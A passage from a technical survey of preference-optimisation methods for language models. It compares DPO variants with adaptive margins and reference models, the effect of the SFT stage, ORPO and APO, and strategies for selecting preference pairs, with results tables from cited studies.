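$$\text{PMI}(y \mid x) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

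If $d$ is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's, the target is

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\, e^{-\max(0,\, d)}$$

The target is largest for pairs whose chosen response is no more closely tied to the prompt than the rejected one. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, a pair with $d = 0$ has a target of 1.5, and one with $d = 2$ has a target of 0.64. Ambiguous pairs therefore get more weight, as in AMaPO. The rest of the loss is the same as in SimPO.

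ε-DPO (2025) adapts $\beta$ for each pair instead, by testing the effect of small changes to it. A target changes a pair's logistic weight from the first step, but $\beta$ changes only the overall multiplier until the policy moves, because every reward margin starts at zero.

The table combines length-controlled win rates from two papers. "SFT" means that the researchers fine-tuned the starting model themselves, and "Instruct" that they used the developer's instruction-tuned version:

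| Method | Reported by | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B, Instruct | Llama 3 8B, SFT | Llama 3 8B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Both | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | Both | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| AMaPO | Deng and colleagues | 24.3 | 34.5 | 26.4 | 46.1 |
| α-DPO | Deng and colleagues | 17.2 | 34.2 | 21.7 | 46.6 |
| α-DPO | Liao and colleagues | 21.0 | 32.3 | 24.6 | 46.6 |
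| ε-DPO | Liao and colleagues | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
| RMiPO | Liao and colleagues | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

RMiPO beat SimPO in all four settings. But SimPER, a 2025 method which has no $\beta$ or $\gamma$ to tune, scored within 0.6 points of RMiPO in each setting and slightly higher in one. An adaptive target may therefore add little beyond what a simpler loss can achieve.

### Whether hard pairs should count more

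A pair with a small margin may be informative, because the policy has not yet learned a subtle difference. It may also be a near-tie or have the wrong label. The methods make different bets on which is more common:

| Method | Source of the adjustment | Pairs that gain influence |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Labelled strength | Strong preferences |
| DPO-PoP-random | Comparisons between preferences | Strong preferences |
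| γ-PO, α-DPO | The policy's own margins | Pairs already well separated |
| AMaPO | The policy's own margins | Pairs below the batch average |
| RMiPO | Mutual information | Ambiguous pairs |
| MADPO | A reward model | Close pairs whose labels the reward model supports |
| UNM-DPO | Labelled strength and a prompt scale | Strong preferences on prompts with a low scale |

When a policy's margin on a pair is negative, such as −3, either the policy or the label may be wrong, and the margin alone cannot show which. AMaPO and γ-PO use the margin in opposite ways, yet each beat SimPO in its own paper, so some of those gains probably come from something other than the choice of which pairs to favour.

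Outside information can distinguish useful close pairs from those with doubtful labels. MADPO's large gain from close pairs is the best evidence that they are worth learning from, but its reward model also screens out doubtful labels. DPO-PoP suggests that weak preferences help a model rank answers but make the answers it writes somewhat worse.

The share of weak preferences with wrong labels varies by dataset. Khorasani and colleagues tested HelpSteer3 by holding out one annotator's judgement at a time and keeping the cases in which the others agreed on the better response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was strong. The test excludes pairs on which the remaining annotators disagreed, where errors should be most common.

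### How evenly the researchers tuned the baselines

An adaptive method usually has more settings than DPO, so trying the same number of values for each setting gives it more chances to do well. Rho tried the same three values of $\beta$ for every method, then tuned the additional settings of MADPO and β-DPO one after another. The comparison with DPO is therefore fair with respect to $\beta$, but MADPO had more chances to improve through tuning.

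Khorasani and colleagues searched three to nine hyperparameter combinations for most methods, using a model with 1 billion parameters, and acknowledge that they did not retune the baselines exhaustively. Their main search table lists no alternatives for DPO. For γ-PO, the search selected an average target of 0.02, the smallest value tried, which makes the loss almost identical to DPO's. Unsurprisingly, γ-PO then won only 49.8% of comparisons with DPO at 8 billion parameters. β-DPO won 8.7%, and its answers were more than twice as long. This looks like a failed run, because β-DPO was the strongest baseline in Rho's experiments.

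Deng and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both say that they tuned their baselines thoroughly. Yet all 48 of their AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, SLiC, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO are identical to one decimal place. Separate training runs would almost never match so closely, so the scores probably have a common origin. The new methods may therefore have been tuned differently from these baselines, or even evaluated under different conditions. The two papers do report different results for α-DPO, with scores of 17.2% and 21.0% for Mistral after SFT. That difference is larger than AMaPO's advantage over SimPO in three of the four settings.

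## The effect of the supervised starting point and the reference model

The SFT model has two jobs in DPO. It supplies the parameters from which training starts, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model in the implicit reward. In the standard recipe one model does both, so every pair begins with a reward margin of zero. A developer can also give the jobs to different models. If training starts from a policy $\pi_0$ and another model serves as the reference, a pair's first margin is

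$$m_0 = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_l)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right]$$

With ideal optimisation, the starting point would not matter, because the formula for the best policy contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but not the initial policy. Real DPO runs are short, often one pass through the data at a small learning rate, so the result depends on both the reference model and the initial policy.

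### Why the original recipe fits the chosen responses first

When the model that generated the preference pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first run supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. They then use the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference for DPO, to bring the reference closer to the unavailable model.

If the reference model generates text unlike the text in the preference dataset, the preference pairs provide little information about the responses that the policy will generate. If the starting policy assigns very low probability to the rejected responses, lowering that probability further can trigger the squeezing effect.

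Fitting only the chosen responses is a rough substitute, since the unknown model wrote the rejected ones too. It also teaches the model part of the preference before DPO begins. Suppose this step raises the log probability of a chosen response from −40 to −30 and that of the rejected one from −35 to −33. The reference now gives the chosen response a log probability 3 higher than the rejected one, but DPO measures its margin relative to the reference, so the margin starts at zero.

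### DPO with and without prior SFT

In a small model on a simple task, skipping SFT makes almost no difference. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The correct label served as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one:

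| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the differences are too small to rank the methods. The near-tie also follows from the task itself. When a model chooses between two labels with scores $z_w$ and $z_l$, the SFT loss is $-\log \sigma(z_w - z_l)$. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference model, so it reduces to $-\log \sigma\big(\beta (z_w - z_l)\big)$, which is the SFT loss with the score difference multiplied by $\beta$. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that DPO can replace SFT when the answers are free text.

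Their second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, does involve free text, but only 131 poems were available for training. After SFT, DPO improved the overlap with the original poems by 0.19 or 0.28 points on a 100-point scale, depending on how the researchers built the pairs. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 when only the sampling seed changed. A larger set of 325 pairs, built from just 65 prompts, gave no improvement.

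Larger models seem to need the SFT stage more. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, trained six models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that DPO without SFT often fails to beat a large model trained with SFT alone, and that DPO needs an SFT start to work well. With an SFT start, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4 from 7.4% to 18.9% with UltraFeedback, and from 10.9% to 40.7% with a dataset of tutoring conversations.

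The benefit depended on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, the UltraFeedback run lowered the same model's score from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 10. The two smallest models scored between 1.0 and 1.7 with every method, so the benchmark cannot show whether DPO helped them.

The kind of task may matter as much as the size of the model. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that SFT is enough when a program can verify the best answer, and that DPO after SFT helps when better answers than the chosen ones may exist. In their example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero. DPO has then made the model worse if the third response is a program that fails its tests, but better if it is a faster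 program than the first.

In tests on six coding tasks, SFT was the more stable choice for correctness, security and avoiding poor coding patterns, while SFT followed by DPO did best for speed, complexity and conciseness. DPO can help or hurt because it can move probability to a third response, outside the preference pair, about which the pair contains no information. Whether that response is a better program depends on what the model already favours. The case for SFT is also weaker than it looks, because a model that reproduces its training answers perfectly may still fail on new problems.

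### How long to fine-tune before DPO

Developers usually run SFT for only one or two epochs before preference training. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) found that more epochs worked better for detecting security flaws in code. Li, Yu and Wang trained Qwen3-4B on reasoning written by a stronger model, then ran DPO from checkpoints saved after different numbers of SFT epochs. Their main measure counts an answer as right only if the model finds the flaw in the vulnerable code and recognises that the patched version no longer has it.

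Starting DPO after five epochs of SFT instead of one raised this score by 34.9% in relative terms. The same change raised the score by 14.5% for ORPO, a method that combines SFT with preference training. ORPO did better than DPO after one epoch of SFT, but DPO overtook it as SFT continued.

Longer SFT could have helped DPO by improving both the starting point and the reference model. It could also have improved the DPO pairs, because in this pipeline they come from eight answers that the SFT model generates for each prompt, and a stronger SFT model should produce a correct answer to more of the hard prompts. The ORPO pairs came from the stronger teacher model, so the two methods differed in their data as well as their loss.

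The result does not hold for every task. In the GPT-2 experiment, going from three epochs of SFT to nine raised accuracy after DPO by only 0.28 points, but that model had already reached 89.24% after three epochs. Detecting security flaws is much harder for a small model, so it has more to learn from SFT. The advice also does not extend to online reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found that too much SFT limited the gains from GRPO because the model's answers were no longer varied enough to learn from.

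### How much DPO changes after SFT

SFT largely determines the opinions a model expresses, and DPO on common datasets changes them much less. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

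SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 for Llama 3 3B. Most of the change came within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. DPO on UltraFeedback then changed the probability of each stance by at most 0.13 on the three topics for which the paper lists figures.

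Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference training as minimal, which slightly understates it. In the same comparison, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, a larger change than SFT on Alpaca had made to the stance on immigration.

The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually express similar opinions, so DPO can learn little about opinions from them. To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive responses were labelled as chosen, DPO raised the model's support on immigration by 0.53. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either direction.

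They attribute the asymmetry to a gradient that is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen response likely. But at the first step of standard DPO, the gradient weights every pair by 0.5, however likely the reference model finds its responses. A simpler explanation is that the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds. Multiplying the odds by five raises a stance's probability from 0.5 to 0.83, but from 0.1 to only 0.36. A rare stance therefore needs a much larger reward to become the usual one.

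The study also found that a smaller $\beta$ kept DPO closer to the reference model, the reverse of what the RLHF objective implies. Short training runs could explain this, because a larger $\beta$ produces larger updates early in training.

A comparison of the models' internal activity is consistent with the results on opinions. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repeating itself and agreeing with the user's stated beliefs (sycophancy). For each behaviour, they identified a small set of internal units that predict it and found the few directions along which the activity of those units varies most. They then measured the overlap between these directions and the base model's on a scale from 0 (the two sets are at right angles) to 1 (they span the same space).

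| Training | Average overlap with the base model |
|---|---|
| DPO from the base model | 0.94 |
| SFT | 0.75 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.63 |

They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the structure it has. DPO after SFT did not move the model back towards the base model.

The evidence for a difference in kind is weaker than the overlaps suggest, because DPO from the base model also changed behaviour less than SFT did. On one of the study's two measures, models trained with DPO towards and away from sycophancy scored 0.37 and 0.34, compared with 0.89 and 0.44 for SFT. A method that barely changes a behaviour can be expected to leave that behaviour's internal structure in place. The last row of the table also shows that DPO can move the structure noticeably when it starts from an SFT model.

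### When the reference ranks a pair wrongly

DPO in effect sets a lower target for a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly. Let $d_\theta$ be the policy's log probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The reward margin, as regrouped in the previous section, is then $\beta (d_\theta - d_{\text{ref}})$. If $d_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, the gradient weight falls below 0.5 as soon as $d_\theta$ rises above $d_{\text{ref}}$, even while $d_\theta$ is still negative and the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

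Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, $d_{\text{ref}}$ is −3 and $d_\theta$ has reached −1. The policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one, but the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12.

Their correction treats such a reference as neutral:

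$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \big[ d_\theta - \max(0,\, d_{\text{ref}}) \big] \Big)$$

They call the method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, an abbreviation that Song and colleagues also use for an unrelated method with an online KL penalty. The table shows how Hybrid-DPO affects the first update when $\beta = 0.1$ and the SFT model is both the starting point and the reference. The reference favours the rejected response by 5 in one pair, which is the worked example, and the chosen response by 5 in the other.

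| Loss | Weight, pair ranked wrongly | Weight, pair ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logistic loss with no reference | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Hybrid-DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Removing the reference, as SimPO does, also reduces the weight on pairs that the SFT model already ranks well. Hybrid-DPO leaves the weight on those pairs unchanged, and its effect on the wrongly ranked pair is the same as adding a target margin of 0.5.

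Clipping may break DPO's theoretical link to RLHF, because that link depends on a single reference distribution and the clipped differences may not match any. For example, if the reference favours B over both A and C by 5 in log-probability, clipping makes A equal to both B and C but leaves B ahead of C, which is impossible under a single distribution.

To isolate the correction, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback from one SFT checkpoint, which also served as the reference. They compared it with DPO plus an SFT term on the chosen response, the usual remedy for likelihood displacement. For that term they tried five coefficients between 0.01 and 0.5, and 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2:

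| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| Hybrid-DPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The SFT term helped a little, but it hardly improved the ranking. It raises the chosen response's probability whether or not the rejected one still ranks higher. Hybrid-DPO improved both measures and added almost no training time.

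Some of the correction's gain may come from longer answers. The method sums log probabilities without dividing by length, so a long chosen response often counts as wrongly ranked simply because it is long, and the correction gives such pairs more weight. The raw win rate rose by 6.6 points, while the length-controlled win rate rose by 4.5.

Wrong labels are another risk. If the reference disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, Hybrid-DPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. The paper acknowledges this but does not measure it.

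### Stronger and updated references

A better reference model ranks fewer preference pairs wrongly, but it still makes many errors. Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback training pairs, and the best, which had already been trained with SimPO, ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

A stronger reference can still help by changing which pairs get the most weight. Suppose the policy starts from the SFT model in the worked example, with log probabilities of −40 and −35, but the reference has already learned the pair and assigns −38 and −43. The initial margin is then −1.0 and the weight is 0.73. If the reference had failed to learn the pair, the weight would be near 0.5. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that a similar model was able to learn.

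Pre-DPO (2025) first trains a model on the preferences, then uses it as the reference for a new run that starts again from the original policy. Yuan and colleagues did much the same in their main experiments, using a model trained with SimPO as the reference, and also added a constant target margin. Together, these changes raised Hybrid-DPO's length-controlled win rate for Llama 3 8B from 28.8% to 34.7%. Removing only the stronger reference lowered it to 29.3%, while removing only the target margin lowered it to 33.2%. A good deal of the paper's headline 41.2% relative gain over DPO therefore comes from the reference, not just the clipping.

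TR-DPO (2025) updates the reference during training, either by blending the policy's parameters into it or by periodically replacing it with the current policy. After a full replacement, every margin returns to zero and every weight to 0.5. In the worked pair, the weight would rise from 0.27 to 0.5, so the pair would keep changing the policy.

Each replacement also resets the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. If every round reached its best policy for the same reward $r$, the result after $k$ rounds would be

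$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\big(k\, r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the best policy for the original reference with $\beta$ divided by $k$. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 2$, the better response has a probability of 0.62 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.88 after four. Frequent updates therefore allow the policy to travel much further than the stated $\beta$ suggests.

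TR-DPO beat DPO in all four settings that Yuan and colleagues tested, but by very different amounts:

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 35.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 24.3% | 31.8% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 40.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% |

On AlpacaEval 2, an updated reference model had a slightly higher length-controlled win rate than no reference model for Llama and a lower one for Mistral, so neither choice is clearly better across model families.

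### ORPO: one stage and no reference

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, is a 2024 method that merges SFT and preference training into one loss and needs no reference model. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses. In the form that Feng and Pilanci give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left( \log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1 - p_l} \right)$$

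The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over tokens. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is smaller when the chosen response has higher odds than the rejected one.

With small values of $\lambda$, ORPO is close to plain SFT. In the worked pair before training, the chosen and rejected responses have average token probabilities of 0.37 and 0.17, assuming lengths of 40 and 20 tokens, so their odds are 0.58 and 0.21. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the gradient pushes the chosen response's average log probability up with a strength of 1.04 and the rejected one's down with a strength of only 0.03. At $\lambda = 1$, the strengths are 1.42 and 0.32, whereas DPO's two pushes are always equal.

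This imbalance fits the finding on security flaws, where ORPO depended less than DPO on the length of the earlier SFT stage. ORPO continues SFT throughout training, so it can make up for a short first stage. Feng and Pilanci also found that ORPO depended less on starting from an SFT model.

ORPO was not better than DPO overall in these tests. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, ORPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO (12.9% against 18.9%) but a higher MT-Bench score (6.0 against 3.9). ORPO also used about 20% more computation, even though it has no reference model to run, so the expected saving depends on the implementation. For these scores, both methods started from an SFT model, so the comparison does not test ORPO's main attraction, which is that a developer can skip the separate SFT stage.

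Yin and colleagues combine the stages in another way and keep the reference. Their method, adaptive preference optimisation (APO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities under the current policy. Training begins mostly as SFT and shifts towards DPO as the policy learns to write the chosen responses. On their six coding tasks, APO matched or beat both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO. Code is fairly predictable, so $\alpha$ can rise close to 1. In open-ended writing, where many words could come next, it might stay near 0.4, and the SFT loss would then keep more than half of the weight to the end of training.

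## Choosing preference pairs and building batches

An offline DPO run learns only from the pairs in its dataset. A developer with several responses to each prompt must therefore choose which two to compare, and may also discard some pairs before or during training. Some studies favour a wide gap in quality between the two responses, while others find that the gap hardly matters. Studies also disagree about whether to keep the easiest or the hardest pairs. Differences in who wrote the responses explain part of this disagreement.

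### The quality of chosen and rejected responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the two responses separately. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, and ranked them with a reward model. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, which was 12.7% before it:

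| Rank of the response that varies | Chosen varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected varies, chosen is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5% | – |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Worst | – | 36.5% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one from high to worst quality added 2.9. A wide gap between their reward scores usually comes with a better chosen response. When the chosen responses were kept identical, widening the gap by 1.6 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it by 3.2 raised the win rate by only 0.8. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

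Their theory assumes that the chosen response comes from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected one, independently, from $\pi_l$. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the dataset then ranks $a$ above $b$ with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ and $b$ above $a$ with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The best margin is the log of the ratio between these two, and the policy that gives every pair its best margin is

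$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula holds even if preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the result is $\pi_w$, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. That limit is much weaker at the values of $\beta$ developers normally use. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the weight of a response by about 1,000 if it is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, so the policy can show whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses much more strongly than the chosen responses do.

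A second theorem covers training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. The gradient of a policy's log probability averages to zero over its own samples. If $\beta$ is small and all pairs have nearly equal weights, the gradient terms that lower the probability of rejected responses therefore cancel on average, leaving ordinary SFT on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses.

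SFT alone thus came close to the best offline DPO run's 36.5%. The chosen responses must have been much better than the model's own, so copying them produced most of the improvement. In the SLiC-HF experiment with Reddit summaries, by contrast, further SFT on the preferred summaries helped only a little, and adding the rejected ones produced the large gain.

The source of the rejected response can also matter more than its score. Pan and colleagues mixed in pairs that used the model's own responses as the rejected ones, keeping the average quality of the chosen responses the same. When these pairs made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger change than any they got by varying the rejected response's rank. When the chosen responses were poor, the same mixture raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

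### Picking pairs from a model's own samples

The gap matters far more when one model writes both responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from each of four Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models and scored them with a reward model. The usual rule is to use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. As the number of samples grew from five to 200, this rule stopped improving the trained models and often made them worse.

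To find a better rule, they treated the rewards for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and the ones nearest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. Seven responses give 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 policies from each model.

Pairing a response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the usual rule, while pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.6%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may often be obviously broken, so a model can learn to avoid it without learning much about quality.

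Their final recipe takes the best of all samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but in a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Avoiding the extremes may therefore matter more than hitting a particular point. With 400 samples, the recipe reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual rule in their own runs. However, the SimPO paper had reported 48.2% for DPO with the usual rule and only five samples.

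Both studies found that the chosen response should be as good as possible. Using a rejected response that was nearly as good lowered performance by 13.6 points in this study and by 2.9 in the one by Pan and colleagues. The source of the responses probably explains the difference. A model gains little from imitating text it already writes, so with on-policy pairs it learns almost entirely from the contrast between the two responses. Responses from better writers are worth imitating even without that contrast.

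### Why the opponents matter

Pan and colleagues prove the same rule for one training step as Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) do in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A response becomes more likely if its true average win rate against the responses it is paired with in the dataset is higher than the win rate the policy's implicit reward predicts. At the first step, the predicted rate is 50% for every response, so a mediocre response paired only with bad ones becomes more likely, and a good response paired only with better ones becomes less likely.

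The same theorems state that a response missing from the dataset keeps its probability. This result assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a language model. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

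They then studied best-of-$K$ sampling, in which a reward function picks the best of $K$ responses to compare with one further response. In a simplified model with numerical answers, this raises an upper bound on the size of the gradient when the policy is far from its target, and makes the loss more sharply curved. The curvature advantage disappears near the target, and a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient, so the analysis only suggests faster learning.

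Their test with Tülu 3 8B gave modest gains. Replacing the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the SFT model's own samples produced a policy that beat ordinary DPO 52.7% of the time. A second round, using samples from that policy, raised the win rate to 58.6%, but the model had by then trained for longer.

### Delta learning: two weak responses

A strong model can improve by learning from the difference between two weak responses, even though SFT on weak responses can make it worse. The quality of the chosen responses therefore need not set a ceiling on the model's. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. On a suite of 11 benchmarks, the result matched Tülu 3, which had the same base model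 but used much stronger models to produce its preference data. The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression.

The formula from Pan and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose responses are poor, fair or good, and the model in training already writes better ones than either of the models that supply the pairs:

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
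| Chosen responses | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

Only 15% of the chosen responses are good, so a model that copied them would get worse. DPO instead multiplies the reference probabilities by the ratio between the first two rows, which is highest for good responses. It also amplifies any other consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. If the 3-billion-parameter model also wrote longer answers, the policy would learn to write longer ones.

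The ablations by Pan and colleagues are compatible with this effect. Pairing the two lowest-ranked of the five responses raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, which is more than half of the gain from the best pairs. They found that higher-quality chosen responses help when a developer can get them, but this does not rule out learning from weak ones.

Delta learning conflicts more directly with *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024). At the start of each epoch, the policy generates a new response to every prompt, and the method drops the pair if a reward model scores the new response above the chosen one. Morimura and colleagues argue that making a good response less likely does little harm, because a model can generate many others, but making a poor one more likely takes probability from better responses. In their experiments with small Pythia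 models, filtering improved DPO on data of mixed quality. The filter would probably discard most of the pairs that Geng and colleagues used. However, those pairs always contrast the same two models, so the direction of improvement is consistent, which may not be true of a mixed dataset.

### Doubtful labels and hard pairs

Reward model scores often contradict the labels in public preference datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five datasets with a single reward model. Its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, TuluDPO and a dataset named after the ORPO method. The match was closer for the fifth, a code dataset, because mistakes in code are easier to spot. Some of the mismatched pairs are near-ties, and the reward model makes errors too, so the share of wrong labels is probably smaller than these figures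 suggest.

The researchers used the scores to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They first kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a fairly high-scoring chosen response and a label the reward model agreed with. They then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 pairs that ask for information or reasoning. The table gives the average score over 14 benchmarks for two models with the same SFT data:

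| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | About 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| First filtered mixture | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The first mixture barely improved Llama's average and lowered its scores for code and instruction-following. Most of the gain over TuluDPO came from the 20,000 pairs added afterwards, so the range of tasks seems to matter at least as much as the reliability of the labels. Data selection can also reduce likelihood displacement, by filtering pairs according to the similarity of the model's representations.

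A method that keeps hard pairs does almost the reverse of this filter. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* scores each pair with an existing DPO model and its reference, then keeps the 10% with the smallest implicit reward gap. The gap has a sign, so pairs that the scoring model ranks the wrong way round come first. Scoring takes four forward passes per pair, and developers can reuse the result for later runs. The table shows the length-controlled win rate of Tülu 3 8B after training on each selection:

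| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84% | 16.58% | 17.92% |
| Skywork | 18.13% | 19.60% | 20.56% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44% | 17.53% | 18.41% |
| RLHFlow | 18.74% | 18.57% | 19.85% |

Training on a selected tenth of the pairs matched training on the full dataset, but a random tenth came close and, on Skywork, did better than the full dataset. Selection raised the score by 0.9 to 1.3 points over random choice, which is less than the standard error that other studies report for a single AlpacaEval score. The theoretical argument, that small gaps produce large gradient weights, is also weak because the gaps come from the scoring model, while a new policy starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair.

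*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the opposite advice on low-margin pairs. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on pairs of Reddit summaries and marked the pair with the lowest reward margin for each prompt as a tie. Removing these pairs, about 15% of the data, improved the summaries. The scoring model had been trained on the same pairs, so a low margin meant that training had failed to fit the label. If the scoring model was trained on other data, a low margin may show only that the model's implicit reward is unreliable for that kind of text.

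### Ties and unpaired labels

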